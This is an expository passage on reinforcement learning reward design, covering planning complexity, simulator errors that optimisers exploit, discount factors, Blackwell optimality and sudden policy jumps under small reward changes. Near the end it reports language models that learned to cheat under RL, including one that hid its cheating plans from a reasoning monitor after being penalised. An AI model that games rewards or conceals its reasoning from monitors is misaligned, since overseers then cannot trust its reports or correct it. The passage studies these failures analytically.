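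*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998) examines the problem of deciding whether any plan reaches a goal with more than a required probability. For compact descriptions, this problem is EXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. It has been proven that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. If the number of steps in a plan is limited to a polynomial in the description's length, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general algorithm either, but nobody has proved it.

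Maximising a discounted return can be recast as maximising the chance of reaching a goal. We rescale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let the run end at each step with probability 1 − γ. We count that ending as a success with probability equal to the rescaled reward. The chance of success is then 1 − γ times the expected return, so the same policy maximises both. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk therefore classify the discounted problem as EXP-complete too. They add that the equivalence may require discount factors exponentially close to 1 when the description is compact, so a designer who uses γ = 0.99 may not face the hardest cases.

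Even if a computer found the best policy, it might be too long to write out for the designer. In some compactly described environments, every plan that works is exponentially long. Approximating the best policy may not avoid the difficulty, because Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk know of no result showing that the worst case is easier for methods that sample from a simulator.

*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) catalogues many variants of Markov decision problems with a limited number of steps, from those that suit parallel computers well to those that need exponential memory. According to a later paper, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, computing the optimal policy in polynomial time can be provably impossible when the agent has incomplete information about the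 state or when the problem is described very compactly.

Repairing a reward function can be hard even when the whole table is known. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) starts with existing rewards and a list of allowed actions for each state. The goal is to find the smallest change to the rewards that makes every nearly optimal policy take only allowed actions in the states it reaches. This problem is NP-hard, and so is approximating the smallest change to within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

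The problem is hard because the designer wants the smallest change to her rewards, and the allowed actions can leave exponentially many policies open, each of which may require a different change. If she doesn't mind changing the rewards drastically, she can put a huge penalty on every forbidden action, which works whenever some allowed policy exists. Banihashem and colleagues also show that the problem becomes easy if actions don't affect the next state. The best policy then takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so the designer can fix the states one at a time.

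These worst-case results all rule out a fast general procedure for finding the best policy for any compact simulator and reward function, but they don't show that an ordinary task is hard. A geometric series is enough to solve the delivery robot's task, and reinforcement learning had already succeeded in backgammon and elevator control when Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk wrote their paper. People can still fail to predict the best policy when it is easy to compute. The delivery robot has only ten states, but comparing its rewards one by one gives the wrong prediction.

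If the optimal policy is infeasible to compute, the designer can't work it out in advance, and training is unlikely to find it. She then has to predict the policy that training will produce, which depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward function and environment. If training does find the optimal policy, she can use training to discover what that policy is, but this is slow, and she has to choose the rewards before she can start.

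### When the simulator is wrong

So far we have assumed that the dynamics are correct. But a simulator's dynamics contain errors, so even a perfect optimiser finds only the policy that is best in the simulator.

Random errors in a simulator don't cancel out when an optimiser picks the policy with the highest simulated return. If a hundred routes are equally good in reality, but the simulator overrates half of them by 0.05 and underrates the other half by 0.05, the average error is zero, yet the optimiser will always pick an overrated route. If the errors vary in size, the more policies the optimiser searches, the larger the overestimate it is likely to find.

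*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about programs that search by artificial evolution. Such a program scores many candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. Like reinforcement learning, it maximises a score in a simulator, so it can exploit the same kind of error.

In 1997 Feldt used this method to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks on to a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Solutions scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They created a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the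 simulator recorded no stress for extremely violent landings. Rewarding low stress was sensible, but the simulator's physics had an error.

In a second case, from work by Cheney and colleagues on soft robots, the simulator's accuracy depended on the robot's body. To save computation, the simulator advanced time in larger steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells. During a large time step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The simulator may have been accurate enough for the bodies the researchers had in mind, but evolution produced bodies for which it was not.

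Cheney's team repaired the simulator by raising the minimum body size, increasing the damping at ground contact and changing how it chose the time step. Such repairs aren't always enough. In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists ruled this out, but the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The collection shows that a simulator can contain errors that the people who built or used it had not noticed. It can't show how often such errors spoil a search, because it consists of surprising cases.

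Many simulators are now themselves learned from data. The usual method trains a model to predict the next state with the smallest average error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one transition that an agent learns to visit again and again. They propose to choose the simulator that minimises

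max over π of |J(π, real) − J(π, simulated)|

where J(π, real) is a policy's expected return under the true dynamics and J(π, simulated) is its expected return in the simulator. The simulator has to be accurate for whichever policy exposes its largest error. It may ignore anything that doesn't affect returns, such as the static on a television in the background, which an ordinary model would waste capacity trying to predict.

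Small errors in the one-step probabilities can matter because they add up over a run. Dann and colleagues bound the gap in returns by the largest such error multiplied by R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, that multiplier is 10,000, so an error of 0.001 could shift a policy's return by as much as 10, when the highest possible return is 100. Most policies will stay well below this limit.

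Checking every policy is infeasible, so Dann and colleagues turn the search for bad ones into another reinforcement learning problem. They keep the true dynamics but replace the task's rewards with the simulator's prediction error at each step. An agent that maximises these rewards seeks out where the simulator is most wrong. They collect real data there, retrain the simulator, and repeat. They prove that the highest return in this error-seeking problem, times a constant, is an upper bound on the gap in returns for the original task. Because it is only an upper bound, a policy that finds large prediction errors may not gain any return from them.

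The method was tested on five simulated control tasks, with initial training data that under-represented difficult regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. In those regions, a standard model's prediction error was 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the new method's. On the pendulum task, the new method had a higher average error than the standard model (0.076 against 0.055) but a lower error in the difficult regions (0.081 against 0.178). The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it could collect more data where it was weak, while the standard model learned only from the initial data.

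In a second experiment, closer to a designer's situation, the researchers collected data for a million steps, trained a fresh policy entirely inside each learned simulator, and measured its return in the original environment. Policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained with a baseline that gathered its data by ordinary reward-seeking failed on three. The original environment was also a physics simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on an actual robot.

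The guarantees also hold only if the training data have enough coverage, meaning that they include the states that an exploiting policy would visit. Dann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they use the error-seeking agent to improve coverage. Their main analysis also takes the reward function as given. The delivery robot with b = 0.01 would stay at its dock even in a simulator that met their standard perfectly, because the mistake is in the rewards.

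## What does the discount factor change?

The designer can make delivery this robot's optimal policy by lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.98, without changing its rewards or simulator. Staying at the dock forever is then worth 0.01/0.02 = 0.50, and delivering at once is worth 0.98⁹ = 0.834.

Such a small change matters because it halves the robot's effective horizon, which researchers use as a measure of how far ahead an agent looks. The effective horizon is the sum of the weights on successive steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 50 for 0.98, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. *Why wait?* (2026) describes it as common to interpret γ as the chance that the process continues after each step. Under this interpretation, the effective horizon is the average length of a run.

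Rewards beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, the steps after the first 100 carry about 37 percent of the total weight. A large reward well beyond the horizon can change the best policy.

### Too impatient or too patient

Delivering at once is better than staying when γ⁹ is greater than 0.01/(1 − γ), which is the same as

γ⁹(1 − γ) > 0.01

This holds for γ between about 0.68 and 0.989.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Staying for ever | Delivering at once | Optimal policy |
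|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.002 | stay |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.033 | 0.040 | deliver |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.387 | deliver |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.834 | deliver |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.000 | 0.914 | stay |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10.000 | 0.991 | stay |

When γ is low, the parcel is too far away to be worth the trip. When γ is high, staying to collect bonuses forever is worth more than delivering the parcel, because the value of staying grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the value of one delivery never exceeds 1.

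A designer whose robot won't leave its dock might think it is too short-sighted and raise γ. This can work if γ was 0.6, but if γ was 0.99, raising it makes staying even more attractive. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so the designer can't tell them apart by watching it. If the bonus is above 0.039, the robot stays at every discount factor, because the left side of the inequality peaks at that value, when γ = 0.9.

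Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies a similar problem, called a distracting long-horizon problem, in which more patience always helps. An agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward ε on every step, or travel H steps to a place where it can collect 1 on every step. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and travelling is worth γᴴ/(1 − γ), so staying is better only if ε is greater than γᴴ. With ε = 0.01 and H = 9, travelling is better for every γ above 0.60.

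The two cases differ because Denis's large reward repeats, while the robot's episode ends after one delivery. If someone put the robot back on its dock after each parcel, so that it could earn 1 every ten moves, delivering would be worth 9.55 at γ = 0.99 and staying would still be worth 1.00. A designer therefore needs to know which rewards can repeat to tell whether a higher γ will help.

Even when a higher discount factor γ always helps, it's hard to know how high it has to be. If the large reward is 1,000 steps away, γ has to be above 0.995. Denis shows that an algorithm can compute a sufficient γ from the distance and both rewards. If it is given only two of the three, any γ it picks will be too low for some problem consistent with what it was given.

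Denis also tested a learning algorithm on a problem where the threshold was about 0.847. With γ barely above the threshold, the algorithm learned to take the small reward in all five runs, after about 26 billion steps each. The values of the two policies differed by far less than the algorithm's error tolerance, so it could choose the wrong policy and still meet its guarantee of near-optimality. With γ = 0.85, the difference was more than five times as large, and the algorithm learned to take the large reward in all five runs.

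The circling boat in CoastRunners resembles the delivery robot, whose loop becomes more attractive as γ rises. Denis suggests that the boat may instead be another case of too low a γ, but this seems unlikely, because a higher γ would have helped only if finishing the race eventually brought more reward than circling, which it didn't.

### Setting γ for the algorithm's sake

The discount factor, γ, is part of what the designer specifies, since the same rewards and dynamics can have different optimal policies under different values of γ. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists see it as a description of how much someone prefers present to future consumption, whereas reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. Denis notes that researchers typically give no reason for the value they choose.

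Learning algorithms tend to work better with a lower γ. With γ = 0.9, value iteration needs 66 passes to guarantee that its largest error falls to a thousandth of its starting size. It needs 688 with γ = 0.99 and 6,905 with γ = 0.999. Learning from experience can be even more sensitive to γ. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites methods whose complexity grows with the cube of the effective horizon when the dynamics are unknown, so making the horizon ten times as long could multiply the complexity by a thousand.

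Stability is another reason. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that γ should ideally come from the task, but that agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with γ below 1, even when the task has no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) likewise found that larger discount factors helped long-term planning but made learning less stable.

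### Policies that are best for every γ near 1

A designer with no particular γ in mind could ask for a policy that is optimal for every discount factor from some point up to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that one always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) explains why such a policy exists, and the same reasoning explains how the best policy can change as γ varies.

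Under a fixed policy, the value of each state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states that may follow. This gives one linear equation per state. Solving the equations expresses each value as one polynomial in γ divided by another, which mathematicians call a rational function. The difference between two policies' values is then a rational function too, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. For the delivery robot, the value of delivering minus the value of staying is

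[γ⁹(1 − γ) − 0.01]/(1 − γ)

The numerator is a polynomial of degree ten, and its only zeros between 0 and 1 are the two switching points, at about 0.68 and 0.989.

A polynomial has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the ranking of any two policies changes only finitely many times as γ goes from 0 to 1. There are also finitely many deterministic policies, so the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also notes. A policy that is optimal throughout the last segment is Blackwell optimal.

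The same policy can be optimal on several separate segments, as staying is for the robot. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives another example. Going left pays 10 at once. Going right pays nothing at first, then 50, then −50, which is worth 50γ − 50γ². Going right is best for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72, and going left is best on either side. At lower γ, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10, and at higher γ, the later loss cancels too much of it. Intermediate discount factors are therefore bad if the designer wants the agent to avoid the loss, although they are good for the delivery robot.

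Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that there is no limit to how many times the best policy can switch as the discount factor γ increases. One action pays 1 and ends the run. The other leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, so its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …, and we can choose rewards that make this polynomial cross 1 at whichever values of γ we like. For example, rewards of roughly 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60 make the best action switch at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Few designers would write such rewards, but the example shows that a policy can be optimal at two discount factors without being optimal at all the values in between.

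Grand-Clément and Petrik also define the Blackwell discount factor, the lowest value of γ above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. A designer who knows it can pick any higher γ, solve the ordinary discounted problem, and know that the solution will stay optimal for all γ closer to 1. It will also have the highest possible long-run average reward per step.

Knowing where a Blackwell optimal policy becomes optimal for good isn't enough, because another policy can still tie with it at a higher discount factor. In one of their examples, the first action is worth 1 at every γ and is optimal from γ = 0.5 upwards. The second action is worth less than 1 everywhere in that range except at γ = 0.75, where the two tie. An algorithm run at 0.75 could return the second action, which is not Blackwell optimal, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

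For the delivery robot, the Blackwell discount factor is about 0.989. In a large problem, nobody can find it by drawing up a table, so Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound from the number of states and the sizes of the rewards and probabilities. With the robot's numbers, the bound guarantees only that the Blackwell discount factor is at least about 10⁻¹¹⁵⁰ below 1, while the actual gap is 0.011. Allamigeon and colleagues tighten bounds of this kind, but they also cite earlier proofs that some problems need a γ very close to 1. The effective horizon at the Blackwell discount factor can be on the order of 2 to the power n/3 for n states, which is about a million steps for 60 states.

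Blackwell optimality also doesn't guarantee that the agent does what the designer wants. Denis calls a discount factor myopic if it is below the point from which a Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal as the discount factor rises towards 1. By that definition, γ = 0.9 is myopic for the delivery robot, whose Blackwell optimal policy is to sit on its dock forever.

### How long is a step?

The effective horizon is measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which lasts 10 seconds for an agent that makes 10 decisions a second and 1 second for an agent that makes 100.

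Suppose the delivery robot uses γ = 0.98 and therefore delivers. An engineer then makes it act ten times as often for smoother control. Each move now covers a tenth of the distance, so a delivery takes 100 moves and the value of delivering falls from 0.834 to 0.98⁹⁹ = 0.135. Staying is still worth 0.50, so the robot stays.

To keep the same discounting per second, the engineer must replace γ with its tenth root, about 0.998. (In continuous time, *Why wait?* expresses discounting as a rate of −ln γ per step, and taking the tenth root divides this rate by ten.) Delivering is then worth 0.819. But the dock now gives its bonus ten times as often, so staying is worth 4.95. The robot delivers again only if the engineer also divides the bonus by ten, which reduces the value of staying to 0.495. The parcel's reward doesn't need dividing, because the robot still receives it once.

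### When a shorter horizon helps

So far, the same γ has defined the return used to judge a policy and served as the discount factor the algorithm uses to find one, but these two values can differ. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent planning with a model estimated from limited data can earn a higher return under the original γ by planning with a lower one.

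The explanation starts by counting the policies that could be optimal for a fixed reward function under some dynamics. When the discount factor γ is 0, there is only one, barring ties, because the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is one reason a designer might set γ to 0. The number never falls as γ rises. If the highest reward isn't available in every state, the number reaches at least Aˢ⁻² for γ close enough to 1, where A is the number of actions and s is the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. So as γ rises, someone who knows the rewards but not the dynamics can rule out fewer policies.

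A planner with more candidate policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model. A lower γ leaves fewer candidates, but it also makes the planner ignore distant rewards that matter. Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss that reflects both effects, though it can be very loose. With an original γ of 0.99 and a planning γ of 0.9, the term for ignored rewards alone is 90 times the largest reward, even though no policy can lose more than 100 times that reward. Denis criticises such bounds because they sometimes exceed the largest possible error.

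The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and judged policies with γ = 0.99. For each environment, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99 at every size, and it rose with more data. Choosing γ by cross-validation (planning with one part of the data and testing on the rest) came close to the best fixed value at each size.

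In these random environments, the average reward for each action was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a short-sighted agent could always find a worthwhile reward nearby. Short-sightedness probably does more harm in tasks with a single distant reward. The delivery robot stays on its dock for any planning γ below 0.68, however accurate its model.

### Recent attempts to choose γ

Some researchers now use discounting to express something they want. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, train language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For γ close to 1, the expected return is roughly

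p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of a successful attempt, in tokens (words or parts of words). The best policy therefore maximises accuracy first and then, among equally accurate policies, prefers the shortest. On several mathematics benchmarks, the method shortened the models' responses substantially and matched the accuracy of training without discounting.

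Ayoub and colleagues also prove that if γ is too low, a shorter policy that succeeds less often can have a higher value. For example, with γ = 0.999, an answer that takes 1,000 tokens and is always right has a value of about 0.37, while one that takes 100 tokens and is right half the time has a value of about 0.45. They use the Blackwell discount factor to describe how close γ must be to 1 to avoid this. This factor depends on the problem and on the policies the model can represent.

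The same preference for short answers was harmful in *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025), where an agent builds formulas for predicting stock returns. Any γ below 1 encouraged the agent to stop early with a simple formula. Of the five values tested, from 0.5 to 1, γ = 1 gave the best results.

Samiei and colleagues try to avoid choosing a single γ. They first tested fixed values on three grid tasks. The best horizons were 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered rewards, 32 to 512 for reaching a goal past lava, and 128 for a task that combined a large reward that disappears with small ones that don't. Their method learns a separate set of Q-values for each of several discount factors, and how much weight to give each set in each state. As the agent moved from one task to the next, it earned 36 to 40 of a possible 40 points. In the third task, though, about half the runs gave most weight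 to discount factors that did worse when used alone.

The method learns these weights by predicting the total reward without discounting, so it helps only if the designer wants the agent to maximise that total. In the three grid tasks, a limit on the number of steps keeps the total finite. The delivery robot has no such limit, so without discounting it would earn an infinite total by staying on its dock for ever.

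## How far can behaviour move when the reward changes slightly?

For the delivery robot with γ = 0.99 and a corridor of ten moves, delivering at once is worth 0.9135, the same as staying at the dock forever when b = 0.009135. Raising b from 0.0091 to 0.0092 therefore changes the optimal policy from delivering to staying at the dock forever, though the increase is only a ten-thousandth of the reward for delivering the parcel.

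The highest possible return rises from 0.9135 with the smaller bonus to 0.920 with the larger one, so a designer who watched only the return would see a slight improvement.

### The shape of what the robot can do

Only two counts affect the robot's return: x, its discounted visits to staying, and y, its discounted visits to the delivering move. The robot is at the dock on the first step and again one step after every stay, so its visits to the dock add up to 1 + 0.99x. It stays on x of them and rolls on the other 1 − 0.01x, and each roll leads to a delivery nine steps later. Therefore

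y = 0.9135 · (1 − 0.01x)

On a graph, every policy lies on the straight line between "always roll" at (0, 0.9135) and "stay forever" at (100, 0). A policy that stays with probability 0.5 at each step is only 1 percent of the way from "always roll" to "stay forever", because the robot soon leaves. A policy that stays with probability 0.99 is about halfway.

With the open stairwell back beside the dock, a fall ends the episode and gives no reward. Falling at once gives the point (0, 0), and the achievable points fill a triangle whose corners correspond to staying, delivering and falling at once.

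The same holds with more states and actions. According to *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the achievable discounted visits form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional version of the triangle, with flat sides and no dents. Linear constraints define this shape. As at the dock, they require the visits to a state to match the visits that lead into it. Karwowski and colleagues describe the same shape by its corners, as the set of all mixtures of the visits that deterministic policies produce.

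*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the deterministic policies are exactly the corners. For any corner, some reward function makes it the only best point. Every reward function has at least one deterministic best policy, so the policy at that corner must be deterministic.

If the reward is b for staying and w for delivering, the return is bx + wy, and the reward function corresponds to the direction (b, w). Policies with equal returns lie on a straight line across the triangle. The best policies are the last points this line touches as it slides in the direction (b, w). Usually the last point is a single corner, but if the line is parallel to the last edge it reaches, every policy on that edge is optimal. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) calls the set of best points an exposed face of the polytope.

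A slight change in the reward usually leaves the same policy optimal. But if the change passes the point where two neighbouring policies earn the same return, the optimum switches from one to the other, however much their behaviour differs. The policies of delivering and staying, for example, are 100 discounted visits apart.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

We can also fix a policy and find the rewards that make it optimal. In the triangle, delivering is optimal when w is at least zero and b is at most 0.009135w. Staying is optimal when b is at least zero and at least 0.009135w. Falling is optimal when neither reward is positive.

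Each of these sets is a wedge with its tip at zero, and together the three wedges fill the plane. Mathematicians call such a wedge a convex cone. Multiplying a reward function in the cone by a positive number gives another one in the cone, and so does adding two of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives the general definition. A reward function r belongs to a policy's cone if

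Σ r(s,a) · [d(s,a) − d′(s,a)] ≥ 0

for all achievable visits d′, where d is the policy's own visits. The behaviour jumps when a change in r crosses a face of the cone, meaning one of its flat sides.

This definition compares the policy with every rival. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found a much shorter test while studying how to infer a reward function from behaviour. For rewards that depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal from every state if and only if, for every action a,

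(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_π is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, P_a is the table when it takes action a instead, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so multiplying it by R gives V, the list of state values, where a state's value is the total discounted reward the policy collects starting from it. P_πV is the average value of the next state under the policy, and P_aV is the average value after action a. The inequality requires that, in every state, the average value after the policy's action is at least as high as after any other action.

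*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition for a policy to be optimal from the Bellman equation. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for every action in a state. With ten states and two actions, the designer checks ten inequalities instead of comparing the policy with the 1,023 other deterministic policies. All ten are linear in the rewards, so linear constraints describe exactly the rewards for which the policy is optimal, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses.

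The delivery robot's rewards depend on the action, so the immediate reward stays in the comparison. At the dock, the only way to depart from "always roll" once is to stay for one step and then deliver. This earns the bonus b but delays the parcel by a step, which lowers the return of 0.9135 by 1 percent. Staying is therefore better when b exceeds 0.009135, the same threshold found by adding up the bonuses from staying forever.

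*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives the cone of rewards that make an intended policy optimal in a small problem with two kinds of state and a discount factor of 0.9. The policy takes a five-step route through ordinary states rather than a three-step route that crosses one special state. It is optimal exactly when the ordinary reward is at most zero and the special reward is at most 2.539 times the ordinary one. If the ordinary reward is −1, a special reward of −2.6 produces the detour and −2.5 produces the shortcut, and few people would guess that the switch lies between those two values.

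A cone can also be very narrow. In Sowerby and colleagues' grid with lava, only about 0.05 percent of their random reward functions fell in the cone for the intended policy.

### Values change gradually, best actions don't

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses the same jumps through Q-values. If two reward functions differ by at most ε for every state and action, their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). This is because each step's reward changes by at most ε, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). For the robot, raising b by 0.0001 can change a Q-value by at most 0.01.

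*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that the optimal value is also piecewise linear in the rewards. The robot's optimal value is the larger of 0.9135 and 100b. Its graph against b is flat up to 0.009135 and then rises with a slope of 100. The slope is the discounted number of times the robot stays, so it changes at the same value of b at which the robot's behaviour switches.

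Xu's bound also implies that if the best action's Q-value in every state exceeds the next best by at least g, changing each reward by less than g(1 − γ)/2 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is because each Q-value moves by less than g/2. The margin is very conservative. Without a charging bonus, g at the dock is only 0.0091, since staying for one step only delays the parcel, so the guaranteed margin is about 0.00005. But every reward could change by up to 0.008 before staying could become better than delivering.

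Xu proves that if two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either of them the only best action. The proof raises one action's Q-value by a tiny amount δ, then uses the Bellman equation to find rewards that would produce the new Q-values. Those rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ)δ.

Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent large shifts in behaviour. If a policy splits its choices evenly among m tied actions and a small change in the reward then favours one of them, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to that action. That is half for two actions and nine tenths for ten. Even a tiny change can shrink the set of best actions, but a small enough change can't add an action that was clearly worse before.

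Switching between tied policies doesn't change the expected reward. The switch matters when the policies differ in something the reward omits or weights wrongly, as with the robot, where one policy delivers the parcel and the other never does.

Most small changes to a reward don't cross a boundary where the optimal policy jumps. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) train agents on families of related tasks whose rewards or dynamics vary. They note that a small change can abruptly change the optimal policy, but that the relation tends to be continuous apart from sparse jumps. They say one could contrive exceptions, but that they don't see them in practice. They make this observation in passing to motivate a method, and they didn't measure how often jumps occur. It also doesn't help a designer who can't tell how close her rewards are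 to a jump.

### Smoothing the jump

One way to remove the jumps is entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for choosing at random. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The agent now maximises the discounted sum of

r(s,a) + α · (entropy of the policy in state s)

where α, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth. The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q now includes future entropy bonuses. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, the probabilities in any state shift by at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) in total.

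With α = 0.01, the robot's average wait before setting off rises smoothly but steeply with the bonus b, instead of jumping from no wait to never leaving. The wait is about 27 steps at b = 0.0091, 34 at b = 0.0092, and 5,800 at the original bonus of 0.01. Smoothing therefore doesn't solve the problem for a designer who sets the bonus slightly too high.

Smoothing also lowers the return, because the agent sometimes takes actions with lower estimated value. Suppose the designer removes the charging bonus and sets α to 0.1. The robot then waits at the dock for about eight steps on average, which doesn't help with the task, and its return falls from 0.914 to 0.843. This robot has a choice only at the dock, so it can collect the entropy bonus only there, and the bonus works like a new reward for staying. Xu describes the lower return as a loss of optimality in exchange for stability, with α controlling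 the trade-off.

### Does the theory explain language models?

Xu's main interest is language models, and he uses the theory to explain why training them by reinforcement learning sometimes produces cheating, disobedience or sudden changes of style. In his model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so the theorems apply without further assumptions. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, many different texts earn the same reward, so ties should be common. (A discount factor below 1 would break some of them in favour of shorter answers.)

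The link between these theorems and actual failures is an interpretation. Several of Xu's cases involve a missing reward rather than a small change to it. For instance, when training rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of its responses that obeyed every instruction about format or length fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. The incomplete reward explains this well without assuming any jump.

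In another case, OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and then added a penalty whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without revealing it there. Xu reads this as a jump between policies but concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown. He also cites a penalty on the length of a model's reasoning as a tie-breaker, but this penalty was not small. It was 0.0003 per token of deviation from a target, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduced the reward by 0.3, when the reward for a correct answer was 1.

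Xu's experiment comes closest to testing this. He trained two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model on the same data but with slightly different reward models for safety, and their scores differed considerably across safety and human-values benchmarks. But he doesn't say how far apart the reward models were, and he trained only one model with each, so some of the difference could come from variation between training runs, which he describes as common. A third model also scored differently, but for that one he changed the data, by removing about 200 ambiguous prompts, rather than the rewards.

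Xu proves that optimal policies can jump in a model of text generation. He acknowledges that his theorems leave out the noise of training and that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation. Such jumps could plausibly cause the failures he lists, but his evidence doesn't establish that they do.

### How much can a small error cost?

A limit on the damage follows from the same arithmetic as the bound on Q-values. Suppose the designer's reward function r₁ and the true one r₂ differ by at most ε everywhere. Any single policy's return then differs by at most ε/(1 − γ) between the two. Let π₁ be the best policy for r₁ and π₂ the best for r₂. Switching from r₂ to r₁ can make π₂ look worse by at most ε/(1 − γ) and π₁ look better by at most the same amount. Since π₁ does at least as well as π₂ under r₁,

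J₂(π₂) − J₂(π₁) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

The optimal policy may change completely, but its true return can't fall by more than this.

Suppose the delivery robot's true reward is 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 otherwise, and the designer adds the bonus of 0.01. Then ε = 0.01 and the bound on the lost return is 2. The best possible return is 0.914, so the bound rules out no loss, and the robot that stays at its dock loses the full 0.914. Because the error affects one reward and only raises it, we can tighten the bound to 0.01 · 100 = 1, but this is still above 0.914.

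The bound is more useful when true rewards are frequent. If the agent could earn 1 on every step, its best return would be 100, and a loss of 2 would be minor. For a robot that starts again at its dock after each parcel, whose best return is 9.55, the bound guarantees a return of at least 7.55. With a sparse reward, which is zero on nearly every step, tiny errors on each step can add up to more than the return from completing the task. A γ closer to 1 makes this worse. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 20, and a single delivery still adds less than 1 to the return.

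The bound also requires the error to be small for every state and action. A learned reward function, like a learned simulator, may be accurate on average and still badly wrong in states the agent learns to visit. Researchers have therefore looked for better measures of the distance between two reward functions.

### When does a higher reward never mean a worse policy?

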